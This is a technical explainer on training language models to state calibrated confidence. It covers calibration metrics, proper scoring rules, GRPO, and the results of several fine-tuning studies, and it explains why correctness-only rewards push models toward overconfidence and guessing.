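# Training language models to state calibrated confidence

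## What calibrated confidence is and why ordinary training does not produce it

Large language models tend to sound equally sure whether their answers are right or wrong, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little else to judge it by. One remedy is to train the model to state accurately how likely its answer is to be correct, as a number ("70%") or a phrase ("probably"). This is the model's stated confidence, which research papers mostly call "verbalized confidence". It is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which the model attaches 70% confidence should be correct.

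Since 2020, researchers have used several methods to train models to state calibrated confidence. Some fine-tune a model on a record of which of its own answers were right. Others train it to write hedged prose that readers can rely on. Since 2024, many have turned to reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well the stated confidence matches the outcome. Potential users of these models will want to know how much the training improves calibration, how it affects accuracy, and whether the skill carries over to questions unlike those in training.

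### Measuring calibration

Write q for the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and a for the outcome: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means

P(a = 1 | q = v) = v, for every value v.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which questions it is asked, and it can be calibrated on trivia but not on algebra.

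Stated confidence is only one measure of a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from token-based confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes, and consistency-based confidence, which they measure by sampling many answers to the same question and counting how often they agree. The three measures can differ, and some of the best-known evidence on how training affects "confidence" concerns token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

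The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins is common), takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², the squared difference between confidence q and outcome a. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. A model that gives every answer the same confidence therefore scores 0.5, the same as chance.

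An example shows why we need more than one of these. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Here are four ways it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
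| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 70% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE because of it. The confidence in the bottom row ranks answers perfectly, but a reader who took "98%" at face value would be wrong every time.

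The Brier score picks up both defects, because it splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + c(1 − c),

where c is the overall accuracy, the calibration error here is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. With 70 right out of 100, c(1 − c) is 0.21. The model that always states 70% has no calibration error and no resolution, and stays at 0.21. The one that uses 90% and 50% has a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04, which brings it down to 0.17.

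The gap between ECE and resolution also turns up in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement among repeated answers, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the agreement signal had more than twice the resolution. (The pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so the ratio is rough.)

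ECE also changes when accuracy changes, which matters for all work on training. A model that states 95% on every answer and improves from 70% to 90% accuracy cuts its ECE from 0.25 to 0.05, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a general version of this example, in which two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong ones. A difference in accuracy alone is enough to give them different calibration scores.

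Models not yet trained for calibration do poorly at it, mainly in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence models assign to an answer when it appears as their own and when it comes from the user. The models' confidence in their own answers was similar whether the answers were right or wrong. For one cluster of wrong answers, the models gave close to 0% confidence when the answer came from the user and up to 60% when it appeared as their own.

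### Scores that reward honesty

Training for calibration requires a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Let S(q, a) be the penalty for stating confidence q when the outcome is a (right or wrong), and let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The rule is proper if no q has a lower expected penalty than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q has a higher one.

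For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

E[(q − a)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p.

If an answer is right with probability 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 0.95 adds a penalty of (0.95 − 0.7)² = 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725. Stating 0.45 gives the same total, because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally.

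Many sensible-looking penalties are not proper. For example, if an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the plain distance |q − a| gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so it rewards claiming certainty. Other penalties are proper but too coarse to teach much. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero–one score, which checks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 0.5 and so scores 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

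The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better, and the best possible value is 0. The log score is also strictly proper. In the running example, stating 0.7 scores −0.61 on average and stating 0.95 scores −0.93. The two scores differ at the extremes: a wrong answer gets a log score of −4.6 at 99% confidence, −9.2 at 99.99% and minus infinity at 100%, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the Brier, log and spherical scores as strictly proper and notes that only the log score is unbounded. Whether a score is bounded determines whether one can safely add it to a reward for correct answers, as the combined reward of July 2025 does with the Brier score.

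Requiring a scoring rule to be proper does not determine which rule to use, either. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Trained models are imperfect forecasters, so the choice of rule can change which model ranks higher.

### How training works

Pretraining first adjusts a model's parameters to raise the log probability of each next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the same objective on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response that somebody has chosen as the target.

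In both cases the objective is the log score applied to tokens, so one might expect calibration to come for free. In a sense it does. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe the mechanism with a model that puts 70% of its probability on one answer, on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the favoured answer would lower the training loss, and training should not leave such an easy gain unused. To test this, they sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Over more than 650 experiments, models fresh from pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. (When they reasoned step by step on maths problems first, they were not; they came out underconfident.)

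Later training can undo this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third was significantly miscalibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and does not use a proper score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point to the same pattern in OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

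All of this concerns the probabilities with which a model produces its answers, which are different from the confidence it states. A pretrained model learns when to write "I'm 90% sure" by imitating text written by people, and that text contains no information about how often the model itself is right.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without a target text. The model samples a response, called a rollout, to a prompt, and a checker or another model assigns the rollout a reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes policy gradient methods as making responses with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. The practical difficulty is estimating the average. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to do this, usually about as large as the model itself.

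GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same question, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives each rollout the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the rollout gets that advantage, including any that state the model's confidence. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model, and the original version penalizes drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, but 8 or 16 is more common now.

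Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 8 rollouts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only 1 of 8 is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the right one gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 maths problems with recorded solve rates.

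Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a question is the contrast between its right and wrong rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation σ. Without the division, the multiplier is σ². For a question with 1 success in 8, the multiplier is 66% of that for an evenly split question with the division, and 44% without it. Dividing therefore shifts weight towards very hard and very easy questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counters that dropping it gives less weight to questions the model almost always fails, where a rare success may be very valuable. Bereket and Leskovec found that the division also pushes a model's probability forecasts towards the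 extremes, which is a further drawback for confidence training.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the probability of text, but supervised fine-tuning can use responses the model would never have written, while reinforcement learning can only reweight responses the model already samples. If the model never states 30% confidence in a rollout, reinforcement learning can't reward it for doing so.

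### Why a correctness-only reward does not help

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has made models much better at mathematics and programming. But the reward does not depend on how confident the model says it is.

Ordinary training teaches language models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, an answer that is right with probability p earns p on average, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that marks answers right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's date of birth only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random guess at a date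 has about one chance in 365 of being right, which is still enough to earn more on average than abstaining. Most benchmarks create the same incentive. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice when p is low enough, and several groups have trained models with one.

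The reward does not depend on stated confidence. Two rollouts that reach the same answer get the same reward, even if one ends in "55%" and the other in "95%". The expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever the stated confidence q, so no value of q is better than any other. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that nothing in the objective discourages confident errors.

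Indifference alone would explain why confidence drifts, but not why it should rise. Token-based and consistency-based confidence rise because the reward favours always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A calibrated model samples A 70% of the time and B 30%, so it is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always says A is right with probability 0.70. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

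Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximizing accuracy drives all probability onto a single response. Their proof doesn't seem to me to show this, because any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same maximum reward, so putting it all on one response is only one of many optima.

 

The rise in confidence is well documented. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on maths problems using GRPO and a correctness-only reward. They tracked its confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Mean token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model's confidence was close to 1 for nearly everything it wrote.

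Their averages over five maths benchmarks also show how ECE can hide this. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which looks like progress. But Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and that went up, from 0.312 to 0.362. (These values are larger than the ECE itself, which suggests that the average runs over the overconfident bins alone.)

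In the same experiments, the results were different for the confidence the model writes down. Its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but accuracy rose by 11 points, which could by itself account for the drop. Its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so after training the written confidence was barely better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

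## Fine-tuning on the model's own right and wrong answers, 2022 to 2025

Pretraining text contains no record of how often the model itself is right. From 2022 on, several groups created that record by having the model answer questions with known answers and grading its responses. They then turned the grades into confidence targets and fine-tuned the model to produce those targets.

The methods differ mostly in how they turn graded answers into confidence targets. Suppose a model gets 60% of two-digit multiplications right, but only 3 of 10 attempts at 67 × 89. The target for a correct attempt could be 60%, the model's accuracy on this type of problem; 30%, its accuracy on this particular problem; or 100%, because the answer is right. Researchers have tried all three, and each teaches the model something different.

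### GPT-3 and one target per type of question

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to state its confidence after each answer. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and split the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written. Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's weaknesses in it differed from people's, so the model could not succeed by copying how people express doubt.

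"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (2022) sampled 100 questions from each sub-task, collected GPT-3's answers, and used the percentage it got right as the target confidence for the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44 of the 100 right, "44%" became the target for all 100 answers, including the wrong ones. The paper then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. Another version replaced the percentages with five words, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words such as "low" and "high".

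Lin and colleagues point out a flaw in these targets. "10 × 10 = 100" may get a low confidence because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. If a sub-task has one right and one wrong answer, the target is 50% for both. A model that states 100% on the right answer and 0% on the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but the training loss penalizes it for missing the target. The fit to the targets kept improving after the Brier score on individual answers had stopped improving, so they ended training after about 2,700 examples.

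The training questions covered addition, subtraction and closely related operations. One test set had questions with several valid answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", which were much easier for GPT-3 (median accuracy 65%, against 21% in training). The other had multiplication and division questions, which were harder for it. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so the training could not affect accuracy. The calibration error below is like ECE, but with the same number of answers in every bin.

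| Source of confidence | Several valid answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
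| One constant for every question | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On questions with several valid answers, the stated numbers were clearly the best. On multiplication and division, they did no better than a constant by Brier score, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. The version with words did better on arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.127 and a calibration error of 0.106, but worse on questions with several valid answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that the skill generalizes "reasonably well" to both sets, which seems generous for arithmetic. When they trained on multiplication and division instead, the stated numbers had a calibration error of 0.407 on questions with several valid answers, about the same as a constant. This training set contained hardly any targets above 50%, and most of the test questions called for confidence that high.

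"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also found that putting 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. So few examples can cover only a small part of the tasks and difficulty levels. This suggests that GPT-3 already had some internal representation of which questions it would get wrong, and that training mostly taught it to report this.

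### One target per question

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They began with self-evaluation, which needs no training. The model answers a question, then reads its answer and judges whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence. This confidence was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt but reasonably well calibrated with 20, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the model was first shown several of its own attempts. Later studies, summarized in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), found that such self-assessments depend heavily on the prompt and on how the number is extracted, which is one reason to train for calibration instead.

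Kadavath and colleagues then trained a predictor of whether the model knows the answer to a question, before it has proposed one. They called its output P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". With k right answers out of n, the average log loss of a prediction q is

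−(k/n) ln q − (1 − k/n) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = k/n. The copies therefore teach the model its success rate on that question, here 67%.

The prediction came from an extra output added to the network, so strictly speaking it is not stated confidence. They also tried having the model write "0%", "10%" and so on, hoping that examples in the prompt would improve this version on new tasks, but they dropped it when early experiments showed no major gain. A later method, SaySelf (2024), did use success rates to train written confidence, fine-tuning on them before its reinforcement-learning stage, according to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

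The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks listed. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
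| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that ranking can carry over to a new task when calibration does not. After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions by difficulty even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score there was far worse than after training on arithmetic. On missing words, its predictions were uniformly too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

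Such a predictor might reflect what the model itself knows, or it might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To find out, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models, A and B, of the same size but with different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The model that could answer was only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident than the one that could not, so the predictors had probably learned mostly which questions are hard in general.

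*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about both of the 2022 results. A model can use one mechanism to recognize a familiar name and another to recall facts about it, so it could state sensible confidence without inspecting the process that produces the answer. For someone who only wants a reliable percentage, this matters when familiarity misleads, as when the name is famous but the fact is obscure.

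### One target per answer

The simplest training target is the answer's grade, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues used this target in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) and called the method calibration tuning. They collected one answer to each of about 20,000 questions, drawn from 16 benchmarks, from Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They then trained each model with the log loss to classify its own answers as right or wrong, and used the predicted probability that an answer was right as the confidence.

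Their experiments varied which parameters to train:

- A probe leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on its last layer.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also trains small matrices added to the model's layers, so the internal representation of the question and answer can change.
- LoRA with a prompt does the same, but asks in words whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of the "yes" token.

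The tests used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the questions came with answer choices, the probe alone beat methods without training. When the model had to write its own answer, good results required LoRA, and the version with a prompt worked best. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed (from 70.2% to 71.6%), so the penalty mainly helped the model get the level of confidence right.

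About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and worked almost as well as 20,000. Using more than 1,000 improved results further, but the gains slowed after about 5,000. This makes the method practical in fields where only an expert can grade an answer.

Grading free-text answers is error-prone, and the errors become part of the training targets. Kapoor and colleagues compared three automatic graders with human graders on five subjects. Checking whether the response contained the reference answer gave accuracy estimates that were off by 17 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 9 points and GPT-4 by 4.5. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was cheaper. If a grader overestimates accuracy by 9 points, a model that learns its grades perfectly will be overconfident by 9 points.

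To examine what the model learns from right-or-wrong labels, they also kept the labels but replaced the training answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. This model did about as well as a probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The model therefore learns both which questions tend to go wrong and how to judge an answer. It can also judge another model's answers. Mistral 7B predicted which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right better than Llama 2 7B did.

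The three trained models were also tested on an unfamiliar task, a set of 62 easy programming problems. AUROC rose for all three, from 0.66 to 0.85 in the case of Mistral 7B. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21, but ECE rose slightly for the other two. The sample is very small, and Llama 2 7B solved only two of the problems, so its AUROC is unreliable.

The system needs two sets of weights, the original ones to answer and the adapted ones to judge. Because the original weights still produce the answers, the training cannot lower accuracy. But the model does not state its confidence in its response, so someone has to run the judging step and read off a probability.

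### From repeated samples to a written phrase

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained one model to write both the answer and the confidence. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, merged those with the same meaning, and counted how often each answer came up. This frequency is the consistency-based confidence from the previous section, and it may be too high or too low. They corrected it with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that maps frequency to the share of answers that are right and never slopes downwards. If answers that come up 90 times in 100 are right only 75% of the time, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.75.

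They then sorted the corrected probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low" to "very high", and fine-tuned the model to write its answer followed by the matching phrase. A single response then provides information that would otherwise take many samples to obtain. The comparison below is with the same models when they are simply asked for their confidence. MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions, and SocialIQA has questions about social situations.

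| Model and questions | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy when confidence was "high" or "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 → 0.743 | 61.3% → 53.2% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 → 0.784 | 68.5% → 65.3% | 71.2% → 83.3% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 → 0.693 | 63.7% → 60.1% | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 → 0.632 | 72.1% → 71.2% | 73.8% → 80.0% |

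The phrases became much more informative. Hager and colleagues report no notable drops in accuracy, but Llama 3B lost 8 points on MMLU. Some of this drop may be due to prompting, since untrained versions of that model scored from 51% to 61% depending on the method. Hager and colleagues do not report ECE because the phrases have no exact numerical value, so their calibration is hard to compare with that of other methods.

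Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with "very low confidence" gives the model examples of low confidence, but it also trains the model to write those wrong answers. In another experiment, with the smaller model Instruct-T5, allowing up to three wrong answers per question in the training data instead of none raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Hager and colleagues allowed at most one in their main experiments.

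The correction step also helped, raising AUROC for Llama 3B on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. Isotonic regression keeps answers in the same order, so the improvement presumably comes from spreading them better over the five phrases.

Correcting the frequencies requires questions the model has not already trained on, because its accuracy on familiar questions poorly predicts its accuracy on new ones. On FLAN-T5, which had already seen the calibration questions, the method did slightly worse than token probabilities (an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.892). It is hard to check whether a modern model has seen a question, because the contents of its pretraining data are seldom known.

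### A Brier score for confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, kept the simple right-or-wrong target and changed the loss, so that the model learns to write a calibrated number. After answering, the model writes a confidence from 0 to 100. Let πᵢ be the probability it gives to the number i, considering only these 101 options. For an answer with outcome a, the loss is

L = Σ πᵢ (i/100 − a)².

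This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its stated confidence from its own probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the identity for the Brier score in the previous section gives

E[L] = p(1 − p) + Σ πᵢ (i/100 − p)².

The first term does not depend on the confidence. The second is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p. At p = 0.7, a model that always writes "70" has an expected loss of 0.21. A model that writes "40" half the time and "100" the other half also averages 70, but its expected loss is 0.30. The loss therefore penalizes spread as well as error. Training doesn't require knowing p, because the right-or-wrong grades average to p.

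The usual fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy, does not do this. It is the negative log probability of a target token. With a single graded answer, the natural target is "100" if it is right and "0" if it is wrong, which gives an expected loss of

−p ln π₁₀₀ − (1 − p) ln π₀.

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when π₁₀₀ = p and π₀ = 1 − p. At p = 0.7, sampling from the trained model gives "100" 70% of the time, "0" 30% of the time and never "70", for an expected Brier score of 0.42. Always writing the more likely number, "100", would score 0.30, and always writing "70" would score 0.21. The token probabilities contain the correct value, but the reader sees only the token. Cross-entropy worked for Kadavath and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues because they used the probability itself as the confidence.

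If the target is an average of several grades, such as "70", cross-entropy does not treat 69 as closer to it than 0 is. When the model puts 80% of its probability on "70" and the rest on one other number, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 whichever number that is. The loss in *ConfTuner* increases by 0.098 if the remaining 20% is on "0", but by only 0.00002 if it is on "69". Cross-entropy has the same problem with the phrases in Hager and colleagues' method, where it penalizes "very low" no more than "high" when the target is "very high". This argument is theoretical, since Li and colleagues did not train a version with cross-entropy on the number for comparison.

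Their loss has a weakness of its own. Write fᵢ for the raw score that the model turns into πᵢ. The gradient is

∂L/∂fᵢ = πᵢ [(i/100 − a)² − L],

so a number with almost no probability gets almost no push in either direction. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, as described earlier, and for the same reason: this gradient is what reinforcement learning with a Brier reward would follow on the confidence token, only computed over all the numbers at once instead of from samples.

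Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took about four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows the change from the untrained model. The out-of-domain figures are averages over four other datasets, which cover trivia, maths, common misconceptions and questions with implicit reasoning steps. The accuracy figures are averages over all five datasets.

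| Model | ECE, in-domain | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Llama and Ministral became much better calibrated but slightly less accurate. Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on the same kind of question it was trained on. The proof shows which confidence minimizes the loss, but not that a short fine-tuning run will reach it.

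On Llama, self-evaluation without fine-tuning (the probability of "True") had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as the 0.674 after fine-tuning. Its ECE was much worse, at 0.34 against 0.11. In this case the model could already tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well before training as after, and training mainly brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained it on grade-school maths instead, its ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.08 on maths but rose from 0.04 to 0.23 on HotpotQA.

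### What each target can teach

For example, a model might give ten sampled answers to each of two questions of the same type. On the first, it gives the right answer eight times and a wrong one twice. On the second, it has a misconception and gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one twice. The table shows the confidence each kind of target would assign.

| Answer | Times given | Accuracy for the type | Success rate for the question | Frequency of the answer | Correctness of the answer |
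|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right | 8 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Question 1, wrong | 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Question 2, right | 2 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Question 2, wrong | 8 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Brier score of the targets | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0 |

Training on accuracy per type teaches the model which kinds of question it is bad at. It needs few grades per question and gives stable targets, but it treats all questions of a type as equally hard. For example, if half the questions of a type have a 95% chance of success and the other half 25%, a confidence of 60% on all of them is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Stating 95% and 25% would give 0.1175. The difference is the variance of the success rates within the type, and training on the average cannot remove it. Somebody also has to define the types, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for the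 questions people ask a chatbot.

Training a model on its success rate for each question can teach it that one multiplication is harder than another. But every answer to a question gets the same target, so this training cannot teach the model to recognize when the answer it has just written is wrong. It suits decisions made before answering, such as whether to look something up. The success rate can also be misleading when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where a random pick is right about 75% of the time.

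Frequencies distinguish between answers, but they measure agreement among the model's samples, and a misconception can make the model repeat the same wrong answer. Isotonic regression makes the targets match accuracy on average. If the two questions above were the whole calibration set, half of the answers with a frequency of 80% would be right, as would half of those with a frequency of 20%, so every target would become 50%. Over a larger set, more frequent answers are usually right more often, so the targets retain some information about correctness. But a misconception still gets the same target as a correct answer that comes up equally often.

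Only correctness per answer contains the information needed to separate the two. A model cannot achieve the zero in the last row on new questions, because it learns the fraction of correct answers among those it represents similarly. It learns this grouping in training, using any feature that helps, whereas with the other targets the researcher decides in advance which answers to average over.

The drawback of using a single grade as the target is that it is noisy. For a question with a 50% chance of success, a single grade is off by 0.5 every time, whereas a success rate from 30 samples has a standard error of 0.09. But 30 grades on one question give no information about the next, so for the same number of grades it is often better to ask more questions once each. The results offer limited support for this. Li and colleagues used 2,000 graded answers; by their count, SaySelf used nine million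 (100 for each of 90,000 questions). In their tests on Llama, the average ECE was 0.11 for their method and 0.25 for SaySelf. However, the methods differ in more than the target, so the comparison does not isolate the target's effect.

### Why targets go stale

All of these targets describe the model that produced the answers. If further training changes how often the model is right, the targets become out of date, and a model that has learned them perfectly will be miscalibrated. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on maths by 11 points, so accurate confidence targets from before that training would have been about 11 points too low afterwards.

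Confidence training can itself change a model's accuracy, which makes the confidence targets out of date. When Hager and colleagues fine-tuned Instruct-T5 with up to two wrong answers per question, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 44.9%. The confidence targets came from the original, less accurate model, so the fine-tuned model would be underconfident if it reproduced them faithfully.

One way to avoid this problem is to keep the answers fixed. Lin and colleagues scored confidence only on GPT-3's original answers, and Kapoor and colleagues left the answering weights unchanged. But when someone updates the answering model, its answers have to be collected and graded again. The amount of work depends on the training target. Sampling 100 answers per question took Hager and colleagues 350 GPU-hours for SocialIQA, while fine-tuning Llama 3B took three hours on two GPUs. Replacing two thousand single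 answers takes much less work.

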